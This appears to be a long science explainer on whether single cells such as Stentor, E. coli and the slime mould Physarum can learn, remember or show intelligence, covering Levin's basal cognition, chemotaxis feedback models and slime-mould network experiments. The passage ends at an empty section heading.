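# Intelligence without neurons: adaptive behaviour in single cells and Michael Levin's case for cognition beyond the brain

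## What the debate is about and how cells act without neurons

Most living things have no nervous system, yet they find food, avoid harm and repair damage. Biologists and philosophers disagree over how much of this counts as intelligence. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism, is a simple example. It feeds by beating the cilia, or short hairs, around its mouth to draw in water and food. A tap makes it contract, and it cannot feed while contracted. After repeated harmless taps, it contracts less and less and keeps feeding. The theoretical paper *Habituation as optimal filtering* argues that this benefits the cell because it lives in turbulent ponds, where a mild jolt seldom means danger and each contraction interrupts feeding.

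In an animal, psychologists would call this habituation and count it as the simplest form of learning. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated harmless stimulus that is not due to fatigue or a dulled sensor. Whether the term fits a single cell is open to question, because a sceptic can describe the same events without it. Each tap might release a little of some substance that blocks contraction and takes the cell several minutes to clear. Under rapid taps the substance would build up and the contractions would fade; after a rest they would return. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits (sets of a few genes that regulate one another) for habituation and for sensitisation, which is a general rise in responsiveness after strong stimulation.

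A chemical explanation of a cell's behaviour does not by itself show that the cell hasn't learned, because nerve cells also work through chemistry. Habituation in a snail or a person has a molecular mechanism too, and it still counts as learning. The two sides disagree about what a mechanism must store, for how long, and how much of the organism's later behaviour must depend on the stored trace for it to count.

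### Five words that need separating

*Adaptive behaviour* is a change in what an organism does that tends to help it survive or reproduce. A houseplant that bends towards the window meets this definition, whether or not its past experience affects how it bends.

In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021), Gershman, Balbi and colleagues define *learning* broadly as a persistent and adaptive change in behaviour that results from experience. They acknowledge that this definition is too broad, because it includes maturation and shifts of motivation, which few people would call learning. Researchers therefore tend to add a claim about mechanism, but they disagree about which one. One tradition treats learning as the forming of associations, which neuroscientists identify with changes in the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. The other treats it as extracting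 information from experience and storing it in a memory that later behaviour draws on. If learning strictly requires changes in synapses, a single cell cannot learn, whereas on the informational view experiments have to settle whether it can.

Here, *cognition* means taking in, keeping and using information to select among possible actions. Some philosophers require much more, such as mental states that represent the world in a particular way. Even this broader definition excludes some lasting, useful changes caused by experience. Months of training make an athlete's muscles pull harder, for example, but the muscles hold no information that selects one action over another.

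*Intelligence* is the ability to reach a goal by different means when circumstances change, and it comes in degrees. A system that stores information but uses it in only one rigid way has cognition in the low sense but hardly any intelligence. *Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences that feel like something, such as pain or pleasure. None of the other four definitions includes feeling, so an experiment that demonstrates learning or problem-solving does not settle whether a system is sentient without a further argument connecting them.

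### What a cell has in place of neurons

Gershman and colleagues note that single-celled organisms capable of complex behaviour lived on Earth for more than a billion years before multicellular ones appeared. Much of the molecular equipment that neurons use is older than neurons. This equipment includes receptors, proteins that change shape when a particular molecule binds to them, when light strikes them or when something stretches the membrane. Larson (2023), in *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, describes how the green alga *Chlamydomonas* steers with them. The cell rotates as it swims, so its eyespot, made of light-sensitive proteins and pigment, sweeps its surroundings. The light signal alters the strokes of the cell's two whip-like flagella by different amounts, which turns the cell towards the light. Many receptors become less responsive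 after use and recover over seconds to hours, so they carry a crude trace of the past.

Ion channels are pores that let particular charged atoms through the membrane. Pumps keep the inside of a typical cell some tens of millivolts negative relative to the outside, and opening a channel shifts this voltage. *Paramecium*, a swimming relative of *Stentor*, uses the shift to get round obstacles. A bump on its front end opens channels that make the inside less negative. This change opens calcium channels in the cilia, and the calcium that flows in makes the cilia reverse their beat, so the cell backs away. Pumps then remove the calcium and the cell sets off at a new angle, often within about a second. A bump from behind instead opens potassium channels, which make the inside more negative, and the cell swims forward faster.

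A voltage pulse like this is gone in moments. A resting voltage can last far longer if the channels that help set it also respond to it, because the cell can then settle at one of several stable levels. Recent stimulation can change how even ordinary body cells respond. Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues (2020), in *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, gave human kidney cells a light-activated protein that shifts their voltage. The shift shrank over a series of light pulses and recovered when the pulses stopped. Because the light acted through an added protein, the result is weaker evidence about what kidney cells do unaided.

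Calcium also works as a messenger inside the cell. Cells keep its concentration roughly ten thousand times lower inside than outside, so opening a few channels causes a sharp rise. Proteins such as calmodulin detect this rise and relay the signal to enzymes. The rise usually lasts from a fraction of a second to minutes. Another messenger, cyclic AMP, can carry signals both within and between cells. When the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium* starves, Larson explains, its cells release cyclic AMP, and neighbours that detect it move and release more. Waves of the chemical spread through the population and bring as many as hundreds of thousands of separate cells together into a single crawling slug.

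Chemical tags on proteins last longer. Enzymes called kinases switch proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups, and other enzymes, called phosphatases, remove them, usually within seconds to hours. Bacteria use methyl groups on their receptors in a similar way, over seconds to minutes. The neuroscientist John Lisman proposed how a tag can outlast the molecule that carries it. If a kinase, once tagged, tags other copies of itself, a brief signal that tags enough copies will tip the whole population into the tagged state. Tagged copies then tag new ones as old ones decay, so the state persists even though every molecule is eventually replaced.

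The slowest traces lie in gene regulation. A cell needs minutes to switch a gene on, and the resulting protein may last for hours or days. Methyl groups on the DNA can keep a gene quiet for much longer. When a cell copies its DNA, each new double strand has one old half with its methyl groups and one new half without, and an enzyme adds matching groups to the new half. Francis Crick suggested that this mechanism could store memory despite the turnover of molecules, and the stored pattern can also survive cell division. Chemical tags on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, affect which genes the cell can read, and some of these tags also persist through division. Gershman and colleagues point out that the DNA sequence holds its information without upkeep, whereas most of these other stores depend on working enzymes and energy, and may fade quickly if the cell runs short.

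Nobody has yet shown that animals store what they have learned in such marks. Gershman and colleagues report that fear training changed the methylation of 9.2 per cent of genes in the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They also describe an experiment in which injecting untrained sea slugs with RNA from sensitised ones made them more reactive. Both findings are only suggestive. Most neuroscientists think that the marks help neurons make the proteins that alter synapses, but this cannot explain learning in a cell with no synapses. If *Stentor* or *Paramecium* learns, the memory must be stored somewhere inside the cell.

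Ciliates, the group to which both organisms belong, have calmodulin, cyclic AMP, several of the kinases that take part in animal learning, and enzymes that tag DNA and histones. Researchers had found only partial sequences for the NMDA receptor, a protein central to learning at synapses. The molecules found in ciliates make learning chemically possible, but they are weak evidence that ciliates do learn, because they have many other functions in every cell that contains them.

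### Loeb, Jennings and Morgan's canon

The debate over how to describe such organisms is more than a century old. The physiologist Jacques Loeb took the idea of a tropism from botany, where it meant a plant's turning towards or away from a stimulus such as light or gravity, and made it a general theory of animal behaviour. *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (Loeb, 1918) starts from the fact that most animals have two matching halves. When both eyes receive equal light, the chemical reactions in them are equal, the muscles on both sides are equally tense, and the animal moves straight ahead. Stronger light on one eye speeds up the reactions there, so the muscles pull unequally and turn the body until both eyes receive the same light again. Loeb thought that an insect's legs carried it to a lamp without will or purpose, although an onlooker thinks it wants to get there. He pointed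 out that certain insects with one eye blackened go round in circles.

The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings had already tested Loeb's account on single cells in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906). If Loeb was right, a stimulus on one side of a *Paramecium* should change the beat of the cilia on that side and so turn the cell. Instead, Jennings found that the cell turned towards the same structurally fixed side of its body, wherever the stimulus came from. It backed off, turned, set out in a new direction and repeated the sequence until it met conditions that no longer disturbed it. Jennings called this the method of trial. Of the stimuli he examined, only an electric current, which a *Paramecium* never meets in nature, produced anything like Loeb's mechanism. He also found that a *Stentor* could respond to one unchanged stimulus in several different ways in succession, and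 inferred that the cell's "physiological state" had changed. He saw no difference in principle between this and learning in higher animals, though the change seemed to last only a short time.

Loeb dismissed "trial and error" and "physiological states" as vague terms that could never lead to exact quantitative experiments, and he held that the sensations of lower animals, which no one can measure, had no place in science. Jennings had the better observations of ciliate behaviour. Loeb's account fits *Chlamydomonas* better, since it does steer by unequal strokes, although it uses one eyespot and a rotating body rather than the two matched eyes he imagined. His complaint about physiological states was also partly justified. A state inferred only from the behaviour it is supposed to explain adds little until someone finds it in the cell, and the molecular traces described above are the obvious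 places to look. Jennings would probably not have objected, since he insisted that memory and reasoning in humans are physiological processes too.

To avoid crediting a cell with too much or denying it everything, many researchers rely on a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan announced in 1892. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan wrote that no one should interpret an animal's activity in terms of higher psychological processes if processes lower in the scale of evolution and development can fairly account for it. He based the rule on evolution. If higher faculties evolved out of lower ones, a given animal may belong to a stage before the higher ones appeared, so whoever credits it with them has to show that it has them. Later writers often treat the rule as a plea for simple explanations, but Morgan conceded that it may be simpler to suppose that an animal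 reasoned than to trace its action to a complicated history of practical experience, and he replied that simplicity is no test of truth. He also allowed observers to explain a particular act by a higher faculty if independent evidence shows that the animal has it.

Applied to *Stentor*, the canon favours habituation over any explanation in which the cell judges the taps to be harmless. It does not help choose between habituation and bare chemistry, because it ranks psychological processes against one another and provides no criterion for where psychology begins. Some philosophers reject it altogether, arguing that nobody has given a satisfactory account of what makes one process "higher" than another.

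### Michael Levin and basal cognition

Michael Levin, a developmental and synthetic biologist at Tufts University, defends Jennings's side of the argument and extends it well beyond single cells. He trained in computer science, biology and genetics, and his laboratory studies the electrical signals that cells use to coordinate growth and repair. He argues that intelligence is competence at reaching goals under changing conditions, and that brains are only one of the things that have it. Cells, tissues and embryos also have it, in his view, because they can reach and restore particular outcomes, up to the anatomy of a whole body, by more than one route. He concludes that biologists should study them with the methods of behavioural science, and may be able to direct them by changing their goals instead of changing how their molecules interact.

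In *Michael Levin*, an interview with Craig, Levin called the restriction of memory and learning to the brain "just an assumption, not an established scientific fact", and said that his group had found both in cells and tissues. He is right that the restriction needs evidence, but so does the claim that memory and learning occur outside the brain, and that evidence has to be gathered separately for each capacity and each organism.

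Researchers in basal cognition, the programme that Levin draws on and has helped to build, do this piecemeal work. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, contrast this approach with that of philosophers, who usually define cognition first and then ask which organisms qualify. Researchers in basal cognition start with a list of capacities, including memory, learning, decision-making, perception and anticipation. They look for each one in organisms as distant from humans as bacteria and slime moulds, and then for the mechanisms behind it. They expect evolution to have conserved some of those mechanisms, so studying simple organisms should help to explain complex ones. Critics reply that "learning" or "memory" in a cell without neurons may resemble the animal kind only on the surface, and that fitting one mathematical model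 to both a bacterium and a mammal does not show that the two are related in any way that matters.

Levin's views go further than the programme requires. In *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, a profile for LIFE, the journalist McCormick reports that Levin believes minds inhabit everything from the body's cells to computer algorithms. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) proposes that some minds are non-physical patterns which bodies and machines express.

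## How bacteria search: runs, tumbles and short memories

A bacterium searching for something useful often has only a gradient to guide it, meaning a gradual change in a chemical's concentration from one place to the next. If the cell can detect whether the concentration is rising or falling along its path, it can move towards the source. Biologists call this chemotaxis, and they understand it best in *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. Somers and Morris, in *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell*, call it intelligence in one of its most elemental forms. Researchers have identified nearly every molecule involved, so chemotaxis is a good case for asking whether the word "intelligence" still fits once the chemistry is fully explained.

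### Why the cell compares moments

A large enough organism could measure the concentration at both ends of its body and turn towards the higher one. *E. coli* is only about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long. If the concentration of food rises by one per cent every ten micrometres, the concentrations at the two ends of the cell differ by only 0.2 per cent. Food molecules strike the cell at random, and a count of *N* random arrivals is typically off by about the square root of *N*, so the cell would need to count about 250,000 molecules to distinguish that difference from chance. But *E. coli* swims about 20 micrometres in a second, and over that distance the concentration changes by 2 per cent, which it could detect by counting only about 2,500 molecules. It is therefore far easier for the cell to compare the concentration now with that of a moment ago than to compare its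 two ends. Thar and Kühl reported in 2003 that a larger species of bacterium does compare its two ends.

Macnab and Koshland showed in 1972 that bacteria make the comparison over time. They rapidly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with a different concentration of an attractant. The new concentration was uniform, so the cells had no gradient to detect. After a sudden increase they swam smoothly, and after a sudden decrease they changed direction constantly. In both cases they later returned to their usual behaviour. In 1986 Segall, Block and Berg gave *E. coli* cells brief pulses of attractant and found that a cell in effect compares the concentration over the past second with the concentration over the three seconds or so before that.

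### Runs, tumbles and the circuit behind them

An *E. coli* cell swims with about half a dozen long filaments, each turned by its own rotary motor. When all the motors spin the same way, the filaments wind into a bundle that drives the cell forward in a "run". When even one motor reverses, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" until it points in a new, more or less random direction. According to Somers and Morris, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of that. The cell can't aim and can only change how soon it tumbles, but it still climbs the gradient because runs that happen to go up it last longer than the others. Somers and Morris describe the balance between running and tumbling as one between exploitation and exploration, since a cell that ran for too long would overshoot its food and one that tumbled too often would hardly get anywhere.

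The signal starts at the receptors. Thousands of them sit in clusters, mostly at the ends of the cell. The outer part of a receptor binds a molecule such as the amino acid aspartate, and the inner part controls a kinase called CheA. When active, CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate attached drifts through the cell, binds to the motors and makes them more likely to reverse. Another enzyme, CheZ, removes the phosphate in a fraction of a second, so the amount of phosphate-carrying CheY closely follows the activity of CheA.

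When a food molecule such as aspartate binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate, the motors reverse less often and the run lasts longer. The receptor clusters make this response very sensitive, because neighbouring receptors influence one another. Sourjik and Berg found in 2002 that the fractional change in kinase activity was about 35 times the fractional change in the number of occupied receptors.

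With these parts alone, a cell that reached fairly good conditions would stop tumbling and swim straight out the other side. Two more enzymes prevent this. CheR attaches methyl groups to the inner part of the receptors, and each added group pushes CheA's activity back up. CheB removes the groups. Both enzymes act over seconds to minutes, while CheY acts in a fraction of a second, and the cell's memory depends on that lag. The number of occupied receptors reflects the current concentration, while the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a little earlier. CheA's activity depends on the difference between them.

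### Why activity returns to the same level

In 1997 Barkai and Leibler proposed a simple model of how methylation works. CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate, whatever the receptors are doing, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. If *m* is the average methylation of the receptors and *a* is their activity, then

dm/dt = r − b × a

where *r* is the constant rate of methylation and *b* sets how strongly activity drives the removal. Methylation stops changing only when *r* equals *b* × *a*, which means when *a* equals *r*/*b*. The concentration of food does not appear in that ratio. However much food there is, activity can only settle at the one level, provided that the receptors still have free sites for methyl groups.

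Engineers call this integral feedback. The equation can be rearranged to show that the rate of methylation is proportional to the gap between the current activity and its resting level. The methylation level at any moment is a running total, or integral, of all the past gaps. As long as any gap remains, the total keeps changing and pushes activity back towards its resting level. A controller that responded only to the current gap would usually stop short of the resting level, because it needs some gap to sustain its response.

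In an example with invented numbers, activity equals methylation minus the braking effect of food, and *r* is 0.03 and *b* 0.1 per second, so the resting activity is 0.3. The cell then meets a sudden rise in food.

| Moment | Braking effect of food | Methylation | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Just after it | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Ten seconds later | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
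| A minute later | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Food drops back | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Activity first falls to a third of its resting value, so the cell tumbles less and keeps going. Over the next minute methylation catches up and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again, although the food is still there. The food level in the last row is the same as in the first, but activity is 0.5 instead of 0.3, so the cell tumbles more. It responds differently to the same surroundings because its methyl groups still reflect the conditions it met a minute earlier.

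A swimming cell rarely meets a sudden step in concentration. If it runs up a gradient so that the braking effect rises by 0.005 every second, methylation lags behind and activity settles at 0.25 until the climb ends. The circuit therefore responds to the slope, and the cell can keep climbing whether food is scarce or plentiful.

Alon and colleagues tested Barkai and Leibler's idea in 1999 by varying the amount of CheR in living cells over a roughly fifty-fold range. Both the resting rate of tumbling and the time taken to return to it changed, but the cells still returned to it precisely, as the equation predicts. The return is less exact for some attractants, such as serine at high concentrations. Mutants also show that search depends on this memory. Cells without CheR hardly ever tumble, cells without CheB tumble almost all the time, and both are poor at climbing gradients.

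### How much information the cell gets

The equation describes an average cell free of noise. To find out how much a real cell learns about its surroundings, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured kinase activity in single cells and tracked how fast cells climbed known gradients (*Escherichia coli chemotaxis is information limited*). They expressed the result in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cell is moving up the gradient. They found that a cell has much less than one bit of information when it decides whether to tumble. Some of the information it had was irrelevant to climbing, and some was lost between the receptors and the motors.

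The researchers also calculated the fastest any cell could climb with that rate of information, and found that *E. coli* came within a factor of two of it. The cell therefore has very little information at any moment but uses it efficiently. Each choice to run or tumble is only slightly better than a coin toss, but the cell makes progress over a great many of them.

The cell gets so little information because it loses most of what the arriving molecules provide. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), the same group found that the kinase signal carries about a hundred times less information than the molecule arrivals. This undercuts the long-standing idea that the random arrival of molecules sets the limit, as in the counting example above, and the claim, common in popular accounts, that bacterial sensing is about as good as physics allows. The finding that the cell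 makes efficient use of the information it gets still stands.

The most useful length of memory depends on the surroundings. Gosztolai and Barahona (2019), in *Cellular memory enhances bacterial chemotactic navigation in rugged environments*, simulated *E. coli* in landscapes where the concentration rises and falls in patches instead of climbing smoothly. Memory sped up the cells' drift towards food most when it lasted about as long as the fluctuations they met while swimming. In the model, cells with too short a memory could not detect the pattern, and cells with a memory much longer than the fluctuations lost the advantage. The result is theoretical, but it gives a reason for a memory of seconds other than the cell being too simple for a longer one.

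### A slower memory of feast and famine

Bacteria also have traces of the past that last far longer than this and work by other means. In a study published in *PRX Life* in May 2026, Kratz and colleagues examined how *E. coli* adjusts its growth when food comes and goes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* describes the "mother machine" they used, a chip with rows of microscopic channels, each holding a few bacteria in single file while fresh liquid flows past the open end. This let the team switch the food between rich and poor within moments and measure how fast each cell grew. Cells that had lived through fast cycles of rich and poor food adapted to a change more quickly than cells from slow cycles or more stable surroundings, even when their current conditions were the same, according to The News International's *Bacteria can remember without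 brain, new study finds* (2026).

The effect can outlast the cell. *E. coli* in rich food divides every 30 to 60 minutes, and daughters and granddaughters inherit proteins that an ancestor made under stress, so they can respond to conditions they never met themselves. The team's 2025 preprint, *Power-law memory governs bacterial adaptation and learning in fluctuating environments*, traces the memory to ribosomes, the machines that build proteins. Different parts of the cell's stock of ribosomes adjust at different speeds, and together they produce a memory that fades according to a power law, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Unlike the methyl-group memory in chemotaxis, it has no single lifetime. The same model predicts that a cell cannot both grow as fast as possible in present conditions and adjust as quickly as possible to new ones, a trade-off the team confirmed with pulses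 of food.

Earlier experiments measured the benefit. The 2021 study *A distinct growth physiology enhances bacterial growth under rapid nutrient fluctuations* exposed *E. coli* to food that fluctuated over periods from 30 seconds to an hour. The cells grew up to 50 per cent more slowly than cells given the same average amount at a steady level. But this loss was only 38 per cent of what the researchers had expected from cells' response to a single change of food, because cells used to fluctuation responded differently.

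Whether this counts as learning depends on what the cells keep. *Dynamic proteome trade-offs regulate bacterial cell size and growth* (2023) presents a model that offers a mundane explanation for part of it. Proteins last much longer than the genetic messages that code for them, so after a short famine a cell still has most of the machinery it built when food was plentiful, and it recovers quickly. This leftover machinery is more like the athlete's muscles in the previous section than a memory the cell consults. Kratz argues that his cells also distinguish between frequencies of change, which he says needs a more complex memory than earlier work had demonstrated. The ribosome model shows how they could do this, but leftover proteins that decay at several different rates would also distinguish fast cycles from slow ones. The finding is therefore strong evidence that experience leaves a lasting,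 useful trace, but weaker evidence that the cell has learned anything about the pattern.

Lambert and Kussell (2014), in *Memory and Fitness Optimization of Bacteria under Fluctuating Environments*, had found a similar mixture when they switched *E. coli* between the sugars glucose and lactose. Cells passed on the proteins for digesting lactose, which shortened the delay when lactose came back within one to ten generations. When the switches were faster than one generation, the cells also kept the lactose genes running for a while after the lactose had gone. Cells need no special mechanism to inherit leftover protein, but keeping a gene switched on depends on how the cell regulates it. Wolf, Fontaine-Bodin and colleagues (2008), in *Memory in Microbes*, made a similar distinction for bacteria more generally. A bacterium's history may affect it merely as a side effect, or the cell may regulate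 the effect because it helps the cell survive.

Kratz's team also rewrote its model as a small recurrent neural network, an artificial network in which earlier activity feeds back into later activity. The News International overstated this result when it wrote that "E. coli store memory the same way AI models do". The mathematics can match at an abstract level, but many chemical systems with feedback can be written as such a network, so the match alone is not evidence that a cell learns as a trained network does.

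### Anticipation that no individual learned

Some bacteria prepare for a change before it happens. When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacteria first become warm and soon afterwards run short of oxygen. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie found in 2008 that warming alone made *E. coli* change the activity of many genes much as a drop in oxygen would. When the researchers grew populations for many generations where warmth no longer came before low oxygen, the link between the two responses weakened. They called this a true form of associative learning.

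Mitchell and colleagues reported a similar case in 2009. In the gut, *E. coli* meets lactose before another sugar, maltose. Lactose switched on some of the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose did not switch on the genes for lactose, which fits the order in which the two sugars arrive. After about 500 generations with lactose but no maltose, the early response had largely disappeared.

The response does track a regularity in the world, but it did not come from any individual cell's experience. A cell that has lived only in a laboratory flask, never near a gut, still reacts to warmth as a warning. Natural selection produced the link by favouring cells whose genes happened to contain it, and removed it when it was no longer useful. If cells learned the link individually, untrained cells would lack it and cells exposed to the pairing would acquire it within their lifetime. Calling both processes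 learning hides the fact that selection changes a population through the death of some members, while learning changes an individual through its experience.

Mathematical models show that both routes are possible. In the simulations of Omer, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments*, populations evolved to make proteins in advance, in proportions that matched how likely each change of food was. Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021), in *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure*, modelled a common form of regulation in which the product of a chemical pathway slows the pathway down. They found that a simple extension of it could let a single cell learn the statistics of a changing environment and act on them without evolving. Their result shows that a simple mechanism would be enough,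 but not that any real cell uses it this way.

### Does the mechanism explain memory or replace it?

As with habituation, a chemical explanation of chemotaxis does not by itself settle whether words such as "memory" and "search" are useful, since animal memory has a chemical explanation too. A sceptic can argue that these words add nothing because the enzymes and their rate constants account for everything the cell does.

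A stronger version of the objection is that the equation for methylation is not specific to living things. A car's cruise control can use the same principle to hold its speed on a hill. If the bacterium remembers because it stores a running total of past errors, then it seems the car does too. Researchers who treat cognition as a matter of degree can accept this and say that the car has a very small amount. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Levin, 2026) contrasts this graded view with the view that cognition begins only at some threshold, such as having a nervous system or using symbols. Defenders of a threshold warn that defining cognition loosely enough to include every responsive system makes the word trivial.

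Another reason to keep the word "memory" for the bacterium, even though the mechanism explains how that memory works, is that the word also applies to species with different mechanisms. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* climbs gradients by comparing the present with the recent past, as *E. coli* does, but its circuit works the other way round. Food turns its CheA up instead of down, and tagged CheY makes the cell run instead of tumble. A purely molecular description would treat the two species as near opposites. Describing both as making a comparison over time captures what they share, and correctly predicts that both will tumble more when conditions worsen.

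By the previous section's definition, chemotaxis is a very modest form of cognition, because the methyl groups hold information about the past few seconds that affects whether the cell runs or tumbles. It barely qualifies as intelligence, because the bacterium inherits its only search method and does not revise it when it fails. Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use as food and ignores others it readily consumes. Its receptors respond to particular molecules, and nothing in the circuit detects whether reaching them benefited the cell.

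## How slime moulds choose between food sources

*E. coli* is so small that it can test only one spot at a time. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is also a single cell, but it grows large enough to touch several pieces of food at once. It then has to divide its body between them, and at some point stop searching and use what it has found. Biologists have studied how it does this using mazes, food arranged like cities on a map, and a version of the gambler's problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

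### A giant cell made of tubes

*Physarum* lives on the forest floor and eats bacteria, yeasts and other small particles. It is a protist, not a mould, and belongs to the same mixed group as *Stentor* and *Paramecium*. Reid (2023) explains in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, that in its feeding stage, the plasmodium, it is one cell containing millions of nuclei. A *Dictyostelium* slug, by contrast, consists of many separate cells. A plasmodium can cover 900 square centimetres and crawl up to 5 centimetres in an hour.

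A piece cut from a plasmodium reorganises into a new individual within minutes, so one culture can supply as many test subjects as a laboratory wants. Because they are clones, however, biologists learn less about the species from forty of them than from forty unrelated individuals.

A crawling plasmodium has a dense fan at the front and a network of tubes behind it, with jelly-like walls and a liquid core. The walls contain actin and myosin, the proteins that contract human muscle. They squeeze about once every two minutes, driving the liquid back and forth at up to a millimetre a second. Food makes the nearby walls pulse faster and soften, so liquid flows towards it, while light and certain salts have the opposite effect. Each patch of the cell responds to its own surroundings and tends to synchronise with its neighbours, without any part directing the rest.

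### The maze and the tube model

In *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000), Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth let a plasmodium fill every corridor of a maze and then put food at two points. The cell withdrew from the dead ends, then from the longer routes, until a single tube joined the two pieces of food by the shortest path. The researchers wrote that cellular material could show "a primitive intelligence", but NPR's *Slime Mould Smarts* (2000) reported that slime mould experts thought the result "far from remarkable".

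Unlike a rat, which has to find its way through a maze, the plasmodium already filled the maze and only had to decide which parts of itself to keep. In 2012 Andrew Adamatzky set a test closer to the rat's by placing food at the centre of a circular maze and the cell at the edge. But the scent of the food spread along the corridors, so the cell could follow it by the shortest route, much as a bacterium moves up a chemical gradient.

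Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, explained the original result with two equations. The flow *Q* through a tube depends on the pressures *p*₁ and *p*₂ at its ends, its length *L* and its conductivity *D*, which measures how easily liquid passes:

Q = D × (p₁ − p₂) / L

Conductivity rises with the fourth power of the tube's radius, so a tube twice as wide has sixteen times the conductivity. It also changes over time:

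dD/dt = f(Q) − D

The term *f(Q)* stands for the tube's growth, which increases with flow, and −*D* for its steady decay. A dead end carries no flow, so it only decays, losing roughly two thirds of its conductivity in one unit of time.

Suppose two tubes, of lengths 1 and 2, join the same two pieces of food, the total flow is fixed at 1, and growth equals flow. Both tubes start with a conductivity of 0.5. Both have the same pressure difference, so the short tube carries twice as much liquid as the long one, or two thirds of the total. Its conductivity therefore grows at a rate of 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17, while that of the long tube shrinks at the same rate.

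| Time | Conductivity of short tube | Conductivity of long tube | Share of flow in short tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 99.8% |

The short tube would outgrow the long one even if it started with only a tenth of the total conductivity, because it would still carry 18 per cent of the flow. For any given conductivity a shorter tube carries more liquid, so the ratio of the short tube's conductivity to the long tube's can only increase.

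This guarantee holds only if growth is exactly proportional to flow. If growth rises with the square of the flow, a long tube that starts out thick enough can survive instead of the short one. In the example, it would need more than four times the short tube's conductivity, which would make it about 40 per cent wider. If growth rises more slowly than flow, both tubes survive and the short one ends up thicker. Tero and his co-authors had only qualitative evidence that flow widens real tubes, so they could not tell which version the cell follows. The model shows that a purely local rule is enough to find the shortest path, but it is weaker evidence that *Physarum* uses that exact rule.

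### Is it only plumbing?

If pressure and flow explain the slime mould's path through the maze, "intelligence" may be too grand a word for it. Water also finds a path downhill, and people don't usually call that solving a problem. Reshaping its channels doesn't set the cell apart from water, because a river cuts its bed deeper where it flows fastest, which is the same kind of feedback.

A better reply is that the cell does the pumping itself. It spends energy building and dismantling tubes in response to food, and it benefits from the result, because a short, thick connection leaves more of its body free to lie on the food and keeps the two ends in contact. A river does none of this. These differences make the behaviour adaptive, but they do not make it cognitive, because nothing in the model stores the length of a route or compares one route with another. The maze is therefore weak evidence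 of cognition.

Reid and Beekman used a harder, more informative maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. It had more than 32,000 possible routes, whereas Nakagaki's had four. Reid reports that the plasmodia sometimes found a shortest path but often built longer networks. The researchers then changed the shape of the maze. Many of the cells withdrew completely and flowed through it again, and those that did always built a network of the minimum length. This recovery comes closer to intelligence in the sense of reaching a goal by different means. Reid suspects that slime left over from the first attempt may have helped steer the second.

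### A network like Tokyo's railways

A forager has to connect many food sources, and the shortest network is not always the best, because a single break can cut it in two. In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design* (2010), Tero, Takagi and colleagues put a plasmodium at the position of Tokyo on a plate shaped like the surrounding region, with 36 pieces of food representing cities. Over 26 hours it spread across the plate and then thinned out into a network of tubes.

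The researchers compared these networks with the region's actual railways. The railways were about 1.8 times as long as the shortest network that could join all the cities, and the *Physarum* networks averaged 1.75 times that length over 21 runs. Typical journeys between cities were equally direct in both. But only 4 per cent of single breaks would cut off part of the rail system, against 20 per cent for the slime mould. The slime mould's figure fell to 14 per cent when the researchers used light, which *Physarum* avoids, to mark the mountains, lakes and sea that railway builders avoid.

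The slime mould's networks struck a compromise between length and directness similar to that of Tokyo's railways, though they varied a good deal from run to run. Popular accounts tend to overstate this by saying that it redesigned the railways. A version of the tube model, in which randomly chosen pairs of cities take turns driving the flow, balanced length and resilience better than either the cell or the railways. The cell's networks were therefore good but not optimal, and again a local rule was enough to produce them.

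### Weighing one food against another

In the maze and the Tokyo experiment, all the food was equally good. When food sources differ, the cell has to weigh their qualities against each other. Latty and Beekman offered plasmodia weak food in the dark and richer food under bright light. According to Reid's review, the cells chose the food in the dark unless the lit food was at least five times as concentrated.

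Dussutour and colleagues offered *Physarum* plasmodia eleven foods, none of which had the ratio of protein to carbohydrate that suits the species best. The plasmodia spread over several foods that together came close to that ratio, a behaviour with no counterpart in the chemotaxis of *E. coli*.

Slime moulds can also choose irrationally by economists' standards. Latty and Beekman found that plasmodia showed no preference between two options, one with better food and the other with less light. Adding a third option that was worse than both changed their preference, though it should have made no difference. Humans, honeybees and starlings make similar errors. The slime mould probably errs because it values each option relative to the others on offer, not on a fixed scale.

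### The two-armed bandit

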